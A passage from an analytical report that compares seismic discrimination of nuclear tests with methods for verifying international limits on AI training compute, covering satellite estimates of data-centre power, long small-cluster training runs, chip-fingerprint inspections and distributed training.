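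In *Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*, Ringdal and Kremenetskaya (1999) compared the Kara Sea event with two mining blasts that Amderma had recorded from Vorkuta, a coal-mining area to its south. The P/S ratios of the two blasts differed so much that the event's ratio fell between them. They also noted that the event seemed to have begun almost exactly on the minute, as a planned explosion might, but that calculation assumed a source at the surface, and the estimated starting time changes with depth. They concluded that the type of source "remains unresolved".

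Lynn Sykes, another Columbia seismologist, told Arms Control Today in October 1997 that experts in four countries, including Norway, strongly agreed that the event was a small earthquake. The NORSAR papers show that the agreement was less complete, but their objection was to the P/S evidence, which Schweitzer and Kennett's depth estimate does not use.

Wave ratios also have not settled the American allegation that China conducted a secret nuclear test in June 2020. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) places the event at Lop Nor, China's test site, with a magnitude of 2.75. Ben Dando of NORSAR told NPR that the ratios were consistent with an explosion, but they came from a single station and he could not rule out a natural event.

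### Body waves against surface waves

For larger events, seismologists have a more dependable test. They compare mb, measured from P-waves with a period of about one second, with the surface-wave magnitude, Ms, measured from waves with a period of about 20 seconds. A shallow earthquake moves rock over a wider area and for longer than an explosion with the same mb, so it usually produces much stronger surface waves.

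India's announced test of 11 May 1998 had an mb of 5.0 and an Ms of only 3.3, which set it apart from earthquakes. In a preliminary study that Richards cites, comparing mb with Ms screened out about 80% of shallow events and none of the nuclear explosions. Screening out a real explosion would let a violation pass, while leaving in an earthquake only gives analysts more work. But if the same share of the whole bulletin remained after screening, analysts would have around 4,000 events a year to examine by other means.

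The method becomes less reliable below about mb 4.5. Some studies find that explosions and earthquakes begin to overlap there, although others find that they stay separate at the Nevada test site. Surface waves also become hard to detect. Ringdal and colleagues found none from the Kara Sea event, so they could not use the method. It can fail even for a large explosion. On 30 May 1998, surface waves from an earthquake in Afghanistan half an hour earlier drowned out those of a Pakistani nuclear test.

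### Mining blasts

Mining is the main human activity that produces similar signals. Mines use several million tons of explosives a year, and Bowers and Selby cite an estimate of a few hundred blasts a year of magnitude 3 or more. That is far fewer than the 60,000 or so earthquakes of that size, but the discriminants described so far are much less useful for ruling out mining blasts. A mining blast is shallow and makes weak surface waves, and it often has a high P/S ratio because it is also an explosion.

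Seismologists look instead for the effect of firing many charges in sequence. The waves from the charges overlap, strengthening some frequencies and cancelling others, which produces a regular pattern of peaks and gaps in the spectrum. A shallow blast may also send low-frequency sound through the air, which a small, well-contained nuclear test would not.

When a mine fires one large charge all at once, the pattern is absent. The treaty therefore asks states to volunteer information about single chemical explosions of 300 tons or more. In a doubtful case, monitors may need to find radioactive traces or visit the site.

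### How often identification has failed

Sykes (2002), in *Four decades of progress in seismic identification help verify the CTBT*, collected 72 events since 1960 that scientists or journalists had flagged as suspicious or hard to identify. According to the American Geophysical Union's *Progress Made by Seismologists in Identifying Violations of Nuclear Test Ban*, nearly all of them could be identified as nuclear explosions, chemical explosions, earthquakes or mine collapses. Every problem event since 1990 above magnitude 2.5 had been specially studied and identified.

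The difficult cases had also become much smaller, from magnitudes between 4.3 and 5.6 in the early 1970s to mostly between 2.0 and 3.5 by 2002. The press release calls this a 300-fold improvement in the size of signal that seismologists can identify, although the two ranges imply a factor of about 130 to 200.

Seventy-two doubtful cases in four decades is a small number compared with a bulletin of 20,000 events a year. It is not an error rate, because the list would omit a test that nobody noticed, and governments keep much of their own analysis secret. Sykes also presumably counts the Kara Sea event as resolved, which Ringdal and Kremenetskaya would not have done in 1999. The list does show that public doubts have been rare and that closer study has resolved most of them.

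### What a violator can and cannot change

A state that wants to hide a test can use a small device, pick a seismically active region, wait for an earthquake, or fire the device near a busy mine. It can also try to muffle the explosion in a large cavity, which Richards says could weaken the signal by a factor of up to about 70. These methods make the signal fainter or harder to separate from others, but they don't turn the explosion into a slip along a fault.

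The mechanics of explosions and earthquakes do not change, so old recordings can help seismologists identify a future violator's test. A classifier of computer workloads may not have this advantage. From the early 1960s to the early 1990s, states carried out about one underground nuclear explosion a week, which gave seismologists some 1,500 examples. They have recordings of far more earthquakes, many from dense local networks. They can therefore check how often a discriminant misclassifies known events of both kinds before they apply it to a suspicious one.

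The collection has gaps. Most of the explosions took place at a few test sites, and the testers had little reason to disguise their signals, so Bowers and Selby warn that a clandestine test might not resemble them closely. The Kara Sea dispute lasted partly because Kevo had no records of small nuclear tests and Amderma had none of confirmed earthquakes at a similar distance. Ringdal proposed filling part of this gap by setting off a small chemical explosion in the Kara Sea. Seismologists would know its time, place and size in advance, and could compare its waves with those of 16 August.

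## xAI's Colossus in Memphis: what can be seen of a large training site from outside

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) turned a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. According to Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, it held about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September and about 200,000 by February 2025. Colossus should be among the easiest sites to monitor, because it is enormous, its owner advertises it, and the local utility publishes details of its power supply. If nobody can recognise a training run from outside Colossus, there is little hope of recognising one at a smaller or hidden site.

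Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates the original site's IT power at 340 MW as of June. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives 946 MW for the newer site nearby and projects 1,531 MW for early 2027. Epoch AI revises these estimates as new evidence arrives, and another edition of its list gives 1,246 MW for Colossus 2. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk reveals plan to expand xAI's 'Colossus' data center* (2025) reports that Musk gave a figure of almost 2,000 MW for the whole complex after a planned expansion.

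### The parts that show from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a building full of chips needs large machines outside to remove it. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes how an analyst recognises these machines and the site's power equipment. A cooling tower is a large block with a few wide circular fans on top. An air-cooled chiller is a smaller box with many small fans, which show up only in images sharper than about 30 cm per pixel. Backup diesel generators are thin rectangles without fans, in rows beside the main hall. Gas turbines are bigger and have exhaust stacks that look like circles from overhead. A substation, which converts power from the grid to a lower voltage, is usually a grey lot full of transformers and steel frames. A building the size of a data centre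 with lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes AI data centres from factories and warehouses by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Not all three are visible at every site. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published a picture of Colossus 2 that shows no substation or turbines, because xAI had put its power plant across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. In China and the United Arab Emirates, substations are often indoors. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

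Construction is easier to follow than operation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, at 10 metres per pixel, can show land clearing and new roofs, and FAS says that most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, which would give a monitor plenty of warning. Colossus gave much less warning because xAI built it in four months, according to Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects. The factory was also already standing, so a monitor watching for cleared land and steel frames would have had little to notice.

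Thermal infrared images can help to establish whether a finished site is running. SynMax, which sells monitoring services, flew a thermal drone over a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025 and found its cooling equipment installed but uniformly cold. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that satellite images at 3.5 metres per pixel can reveal which substations and cooling units are active, often days or weeks before an announcement. SatVu, which sells these images, also says its monitoring works regardless of weather, which is hard to believe because cloud blocks thermal infrared. But the basic physics is sound, since a large site computing at full power must give off heat.

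### From cooling units to chips

Epoch estimates a site's computing capacity from what it sees, starting with cooling. Epoch researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained why in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch often has little direct information about a site's power, and cooling is a good guide to it, he said.

The analyst begins by identifying the type of cooling equipment, counting the units and measuring their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, gives the heat that each unit can remove. Then

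IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting, power supplies and other equipment that does no computing. To get the power of the whole facility, Epoch multiplies IT power by a further factor, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the water flow in a permit document. Cooling capacity has to lie between the IT power and the power of the whole facility. Google's ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.2, so the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW.

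Epoch converts power to chips by dividing by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a figure of 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, which suggests that an H100 server draws about 1.3 kW per chip. Epoch adds 14% for other IT equipment, bringing the total to about 1.5 kW. At that rate, the 340 MW at Colossus 1 would supply around 229,000 H100s. Epoch's estimate is 276,000 H100-equivalents because some of the chips are newer B200s, which do more computing per watt. Satellite images don't show the chips, so unless the owner discloses the type, Epoch infers it from what the company was buying about three months before the site opened.

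The table below shows the results for four sites. The last column gives the time each site would need to complete the reference run using all its chips.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent | Reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 340 | 276,000 | 1.2 | 10 days |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 | 2.6 days |
| Google Omaha | 237 | 199,000 | 1.2 | 15 days |
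| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 | 36 days |

The figures in the first three columns are taken or derived from Epoch AI's pages, including *Google Omaha* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

Epoch reports that, based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. In practice, the model has been more accurate. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch obtained the true capacity, and were 77% to 118% of an independent reference value in the others. That range slightly understates the error because Epoch tuned the model on the same reference data. Epoch more cautiously estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

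An analyst who misidentifies the equipment can make a larger mistake. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It noticed the error because it had other evidence to compare, as it usually does. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it had six sources, which gave between 139 and 190 MW. A monitor looking at an undeclared site might have only the fans to base an estimate on.

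### Images against company statements

The FAS study tested what satellite images add to public information at two sites. Its author had also annotated images for Epoch's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

The images showed three substations at Colossus. The Memphis utility had published the capacities of two, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW one, which suggested another 150 MW, and in May 2025 the utility announced that it was building a substation to supply that amount. Epoch estimated a capacity of 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW.

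xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. In spring 2025, campaigners sent an aeroplane over the site, and photographs taken from it showed 35, which FAS calls a clear violation. Residents complained, xAI started to remove the extra turbines, and in July the authorities approved 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12. FAS says a satellite could have found the extra turbines, and it probably could, but this discovery depended on free access to the airspace and on people who already knew where to look.

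The other site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024. An image taken the day before the announcement confirmed that work had begun. On 21 April 2025 Khazna stated that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the frame was only nearing completion in late August. FAS concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna had first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025. In its April statement, it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026, which fits the images much better.

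If a state declared a site's size and opening date, a treaty monitor could often use satellite images to detect a large discrepancy. Both of these sites were public knowledge, though, and FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding a data centre whose location is unknown. Even the largest data centres may look too generic to pick out.

### Capacity and use

In May 2026 Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1's computing capacity. The owner, the building and the cooling towers stayed the same. A monitor who had studied images of the site for two years could not have learned from them that another company was now using the chips.

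Cooling equipment, like a chip count, gives only an upper limit on a site's computing and doesn't show whether the site is used for training or inference. Thermal images help only slightly. One of SatVu's demonstrations of activity inside a data centre, presented as a first of its kind, shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, whose machines give off heat in the same way as AI chips (SatVu, 2025).

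Even the amount of computing is uncertain. Epoch AI says average power consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch also warns that "we sometimes still don't know who uses it, and what portion they use", because cloud companies often keep their contracts secret. It names Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative. Colossus 2 has three known users (Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the programming-software company Cursor), but the images do not show how they divide it.

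### How much of the world's AI hardware has been found

Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites when it launched in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that these sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had delivered, or around 15%. A year later the database had 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, and Epoch estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%.

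That is fast progress for a small organisation working mostly from public sources. But the 46% is not a probability of detection, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites and much of the remainder may be hardware it has not yet tried to find. Its searches usually start from a news story, a permit or a company announcement. For example, after the *New York Times* mentioned a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch found them by scanning the county for cleared land and comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. An undeclared site in a closed country would provide few such leads.

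Epoch also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, which "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". Even a single site near that limit is large enough to matter. At Colossus 1's ratio of compute to power, a site with 100 MW of IT power would hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the reference run in five weeks.

### Proposals from 2024 and what has since been demonstrated

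Wasil and colleagues' list of national technical means, which predates all of this work, included remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Customs data might reveal a surge in imports of AI chips, and financial intelligence might reveal unusual payments for them. They considered infrared images especially promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to mask. They also expected that a determined state could put a data centre underground or disguise its cooling.

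Since then, remote sensing of known sites has become routine. Outsiders have measured the power of dozens of large data centres, and some commercial thermal images are sharp enough to distinguish individual substations. According to FAS, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted in late 2024 that satellites could reveal a site's power consumption or its chips. They were right about the chips, which stay out of sight, but too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. None of these demonstrations involved an owner trying to hide the site, which was the situation Wasil and colleagues had in mind.

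Energy monitoring has advanced less. Wasil and colleagues suggested that a monitor could roughly estimate a data centre's total FLOP from the electricity it had used. The conversion depends on the hardware. At full power, the reference run would use about 59 GWh of IT electricity with the mix of chips at Colossus 2, and about 145 GWh with those at Huawei's site. A month of inference could use the same amount. The power also may not all come from the grid, since Colossus ran partly on its own turbines.

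### Could megawatts serve as a detection threshold?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody has tried to conceal them. This is the closest equivalent to a seismic detection threshold for data centres.

Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW data centre fits in roughly 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building would be unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have even one. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment resembles what hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on their roofs. At 0.1 MW, the installation fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive external features.

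The only evidence for the detection rate comes from an open-source image classifier by Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. Even with no misses, it takes 29 detections to support a detection probability of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The National Research Council, by contrast, based its seismic thresholds on a network whose noise and sensitivity seismologists had measured at each station.

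Koopmanschap and Barten are also far more confident than FAS, which doubts that analysts can find even sites of 50 to 100 MW without a lead. The two sources may be describing different tasks. Recognising a data centre in a picture that contains one is easier than searching a whole country, where even a small false-alarm rate would produce a long list of buildings to check.

The test-ban threshold depended on a signal that crosses borders without the host state's consent. Data centres meet this condition fairly well, because satellites can detect sunlight reflected from a cooling tower and heat from its fans. But a satellite has to be pointed at the right place, whereas a seismic wave travels to every station by itself. One SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometres, so covering China once would take about 600,000 scenes. At $15 per square kilometre, the lowest price FAS quotes for commercial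 visible-light images, this would cost around $144 million. A government that took an AI treaty seriously could afford that, and could use free, coarser images to narrow the search, but interpreting the images would be harder than obtaining them.

The other signals are weaker in this respect. Flying drones requires access to the airspace, and getting electricity records requires the utility's cooperation. A cluster's internal traffic, which would be the most revealing signal, does not leave the building. Cooling fans and compressors shake the ground, and Koopmanschap and Barten discuss listening for them with seismic sensors. The sensors have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a country.

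A seismic threshold also needs a measured relationship between the signal and the regulated quantity, and one exists for IT power. Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, a smaller error than the factor of two that Pasyanos allowed for North Korean yields. If a treaty limited a site's megawatts, satellites could check large sites about as well as seismologists can estimate a yield.

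A treaty on training runs limits total FLOP, however, and each further step in estimating that total adds uncertainty. At the ratios in the table, 10 MW supplies about 4,800 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips and 11,800 with those at Colossus 2. The ratio of computing capacity to power also changes over time. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. These rates imply that the largest sites get roughly 40% more computing from each megawatt every year. Seismologists also have to correct for different kinds of rock, but the rock under a given test site does not change in this way.

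The last step, from chips to FLOP, requires the running time, the utilisation and the share of the work that was training, none of which appears in an image. A site just under the 10 MW threshold could finish the reference run in eight to twenty months, depending on its chips, and smaller clusters running for years would be harder still to detect. Above the threshold, a monitor would find hundreds of legal facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres over 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten give a range of 335 to 1,325 from the same 2023 source, which probably undercounts. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, averaging 75 MW. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories draw similar steady loads. A monitor could use a limit in megawatts to choose which sites to inspect, but exceeding the limit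 would not be evidence of a prohibited training run.

### Estimates of the chance of finding an undeclared site

A treaty would need to know the probability of detecting a site of a given size within a given time, and published estimates do not provide this. Koopmanschap and Barten give no probability, but they write that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the sites are actively concealed, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They note that concealment is the least studied part of their analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than public research suggests.

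They also try to use production figures to limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch's records, 15.7 million have a known owner. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a very loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a million H100-equivalents would be nearly as large as Colossus 2.

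*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects satellite and infrared images to work best alongside inspections of suspect sites. Suppliers of cooling equipment and other specialised parts could provide further leads. But the paper warns that data centres under water or otherwise hidden would be hard to find with these methods if their operators kept the secret well.

The most optimistic figure comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that states could declare. These estimates assume that both governments join the deal, that most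 chips are in sites too large to hide, and that Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC hand over customer records to locate the rest. The plan therefore relies mostly on tracking chips with a great deal of cooperation, rather than on watching buildings from abroad.

A share of chips is also different from a chance of detection, which depends partly on how the chips are housed. If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips escaped, about 300,000 would be missing. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could complete the reference run in ten days. A single building holding them would need more power than Colossus 1 and would be among the easiest targets for a satellite, but the chips would be almost impossible to find from above if they were spread over thousands of ordinary buildings.

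## A training run stretched over years on a small cluster

A satellite image can show roughly how much power a site has, but the size of a training run also depends on how long it lasts. A developer who halves the number of chips and doubles the time performs the same total FLOP. The table gives three ways to complete the reference run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 7,900 chip-years on H100-equivalents.

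| H100-equivalents | Duration | Power with H100s | Power with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 MW | 102 MW |
| 8,000 | 1 year | 11 MW | 8 MW |
| 2,000 | 4 years | 2.8 MW | 2.0 MW |

The H100 column is based on an assumed 1.4 kW per chip, including cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about 1 kW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each, and Epoch AI's method for Colossus gives about 1.8 kW with cooling. Across these estimates, the four-year cluster would draw about 2 to 3.6 MW.

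The last column repeats the calculation for the GB200, a newer Nvidia chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists a rack of 72 GB200s at 162 × 10^15 FLOP per second, so each chip counts as 2.25 H100-equivalents. About 890 of them could finish the run in four years. The power figures use 0.85 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, the ratio at Colossus 2, plus 20% for cooling and other losses.

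Training on fewer chips makes each parameter update take longer, but it does not change the resulting model. Each update depends on the training examples and the previous parameters, not on how long the computation takes.

The three versions differ greatly in how easily a monitor could find them. Anyone looking for large data centres could find the 140 MW site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable above 10 MW, and the one-year cluster is slightly over that with H100s and slightly under it with GB200s. The four-year cluster uses about as much electricity as 2,600 American homes. It is smaller than the 3.2 MW data centre that Clymer's image classifier missed, and it would be one of many. Koopmanschap and Barten can only narrow the number of data centres above 1 MW to between 1,325 and 30,000.

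### The energy of an 84 kt explosion

At 1.4 kW per chip, the reference run uses about 97 GWh at any of the three speeds. One kiloton is 1.16 GWh, so this is the energy of an 84 kt explosion. The range of power estimates gives 60 to 108 kt, and using GB200s lowers the figure to 61 kt. Under the magnitude-yield relation for hard rock in Kazakhstan, an 84 kt test would register about mb 5.9, with about 300 times the ground motion needed for a 90% chance of detection in Asia.

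The explosion produces this signal because it releases its energy in about a millionth of a second. If a device released the same energy evenly over four years, it would give off 2.8 MW of heat, about as much as a small research reactor. The surrounding rock would get warm, and no seismic station would record anything. The tester would also learn nothing about a weapon, because a weapon has to release its energy almost at once. A developer who spreads a training run over four years, however, still gets the model.

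Cooling equipment and thermal images indicate power, the rate at which a site uses energy. To estimate the total energy used, a monitor would have to watch the site throughout the run and add up the readings. An electricity meter does this automatically, but the utility holds the records, and the total for a small site would not look odd, since any customer with a steady load of 2.8 MW uses 97 GWh in four years. Data centres often draw nearly the same power day and night, and analysts can search power records for that pattern, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that telephone exchanges and heavily refrigerated buildings have it too.

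### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers have their own reasons not to train for years. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), an Epoch AI analysis, considers a developer with a fixed budget who wants to do as much computing as possible by a deadline. The developer buys all the chips at the start of the run, so starting later means getting better chips but having less time to use them.

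If chips' computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is

L = 1/g

Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.281 per year for hardware, which makes the longest worthwhile run 3.55 years. With four years left before the deadline, waiting another month improves the hardware by 2.3% and uses up 2.1% of the remaining time, so the developer gains by waiting. With three years left, a month's wait uses up 2.8% of the remaining time for the same 2.3% improvement, so the developer should already have started.

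Better algorithms are another reason to wait, because they get more out of each FLOP. Accounting for their rate of improvement shortens the best run length to 1.2 years. If the developer's budget is also growing, it falls to 6.5 months. A developer who can add new chips during the run does not need to wait for a bigger budget, and the analysis, as revised in May 2026, gives 10.2 months for that case.

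Later data have shortened the estimated limit further. Epoch AI now puts it at 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, based on progress in hardware and in algorithms, which improve about threefold a year. Rahman also includes growing budgets and estimates 4.5 months. Across 38 leading language models released since 2020, Epoch AI found that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year, which would bring it to the limit around May 2027.

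*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* challenged the argument by testing it against data on real runs. In a reply, a defender of the argument conceded that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. He still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving as fast as in recent years.

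That condition is a serious problem for a treaty monitor, because an agreement to restrain AI development would probably slow this progress. Rahman assumes that under a strict agreement hardware would improve by 6% a year, algorithms would improve by 50% and budgets would grow by 3%, which raises the limit to 740 days. If progress stopped altogether, g would be zero and the formula would set no limit.

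The limit is the run length that delivers the most useful computing by the deadline, and a developer can exceed it by accepting less. By the same formula, at Epoch AI's current rates of progress, a one-year run still delivers 94% of the maximum, while a four-year run delivers only about 6%. At Rahman's slower rates, the four-year run delivers about 75%. A government willing to break a treaty might well accept losing about a quarter, so by this argument secret four-year runs are unlikely in today's race but much less so under the agreement that a monitor would be verifying.

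### Breakdowns, rivals and insiders

Hardware failures are less of an obstacle to long runs than one might expect. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1-405B, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. The reference run takes 69 million chip-hours, so at that rate it would have about 1,400 failures however many chips it used. They would occur every half hour on 100,000 chips but only about once a day on 2,000, which is easier to manage. A four-year run would still need a supply of spare parts, and the chips might fail more often as they aged.

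Mistakes are a greater danger. Sevilla and colleagues point out that bugs can force developers to discard half-finished runs, which would waste a couple of weeks of work on the large cluster and two years on the small one.

A developer that trains slowly can also lose its lead, because a rival that starts later with better chips and algorithms may finish first. But this risk deters slow runs only if there is a rival. If the other parties to a treaty kept their promises, a violator might be the only one training at that scale and could take its time.

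A longer run also gives insiders more opportunities to report it. Suppose that 30 people know about the run and that each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. The probability that at least one does so is 26% over one year and 70% over four. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A small site employs fewer people, which offsets some of the effect but probably not all of it, since even a modest cluster needs staff who understand what it is doing and who must keep the secret for as long as it runs.

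### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspectors with access to the chips can deal with slow runs much better. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip's built-in software should save a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory at random times. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the training that the owner had declared. The number of chips they must inspect in each monitoring period is

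s = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tm / T)

where p is the desired probability of detection, Tm is the length of a monitoring period and T is the length of the run. The remaining quantity, q, is the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part in the run and holds a fingerprint from it.

Shavit considers a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s. If the run takes a year and the chips work at their peak rate, it needs about 4,000 of them, or 4% of the stock. If each chip records a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used will hold at least one after a month, so the chance q that a randomly chosen chip from the stock holds a fingerprint of the run is 3.8%. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors need to examine about 60 chips a year, or five a month.

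The guarantee applies to runs of at least twice the legal limit. A fingerprint from before the run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped in time. Shavit suggests that a monitor who wants to catch smaller violations can calculate the sample from a lower figure.

Stretching the run over years hardly lowers the chance of detection. Suppose a run continues for another 10^26 FLOP after passing the limit, every chip involved holds a fingerprint, and inspectors examine 28 of the owner's 100,000 chips each year. If the extra computing takes 8,000 chips one year, each inspected chip has an 8% chance of revealing the violation, and the overall probability of detection is 90.3%. If it takes 2,000 chips four years, the chance per inspected chip falls to 2%, but inspectors examine 112 chips in that time, and the probability of detection is 89.6%. Shavit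 finds that even stretching a run a hundredfold reduces the probability of detection by less than 5%.

The method works because the fingerprints remain on the chips, so an inspector can find evidence of what a chip did months earlier. A satellite image taken today contains no such record. The violator still gains time, which matters if the treaty sets a deadline for detection. In this example, the first year of inspections has only a 43% chance of catching the four-year run.

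Inspectors also need a complete list of the chips. For a stock of ten million, Shavit's figure rises from about 60 inspections a year to about 6,000, which is still manageable. But examining more of the declared chips would not reveal any that the owner never declared.

### Limits on the rate of computing

Because developers can use fewer chips for longer, a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP does not imply a minimum number of chips, megawatts or cooling towers for a monitor to look for. Sixteen H100-equivalents would need almost 500 years to complete the reference run. Nobody would attempt that, but there is no natural cut-off between it and a month on 100,000. Seismic monitoring does not need such a cut-off because an underground explosion is over in an instant.

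A time limit sets a minimum cluster size. If a run of 10^26 FLOP must finish within a year, it needs at least 8,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, and a monitor can look for clusters of that size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes time in its scope, covering only the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over multiple months. A maximum duration in a treaty would not be enough, though, because a state that hides a run can also ignore the deadline. A more practical rule limits how fast an unmonitored cluster may compute.

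Several proposals combine a limit on total training compute with a limit on cluster speed. Koopmanschap and Barten list *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which would prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP and clusters above 10^19 FLOP per second. A cluster at the permitted speed would need at least 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach the prohibited total. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* has the same limit on total FLOP but allows ten times the speed, which shortens the minimum time to about 116 days.

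*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is much stricter. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster of exactly 16 would take two years to reach the FLOP limit at its peak rate, and about five years at 40% utilisation.

A foreign monitor would find some of these speed limits much easier to enforce than others. A cluster at the limit in *A Narrow Path* has 10,000 H100-equivalents and draws about 14 MW, so satellites have a reasonable chance of finding it unless it is disguised. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kW, as much as 20 American homes.

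## INTELLECT-1 and other training runs divided among sites

A developer can also split a training run among several sites. Ten sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each would complete the reference run in 29 days, as would one site with 100,000. Each of the ten would draw about 14 MW instead of 140 MW and perform 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the total. Splitting a run this way used to be impractical because the chips exchange far more data than an ordinary connection between cities can carry. Researchers have since found ways to train with much less data exchange, and some companies have built connections that can carry the full amount.

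### Why training stayed in one building

The simplest way to divide a training run is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of every batch of training examples. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a proposed change to the parameters that would fit its examples better. The groups average their gradients, and every copy then makes the same update. No group can start the next batch without the average, so a slow connection leaves all the chips waiting. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the chips update each other several times a second.

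A full set of gradients is as large as the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that one exchange of gradients for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model with 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over a typical home connection of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s). The model needed about 235,000 updates, so training it at that speed would take some 5,000 years. Servers inside a data centre can exchange data at up to 3.2 million Mb/s.

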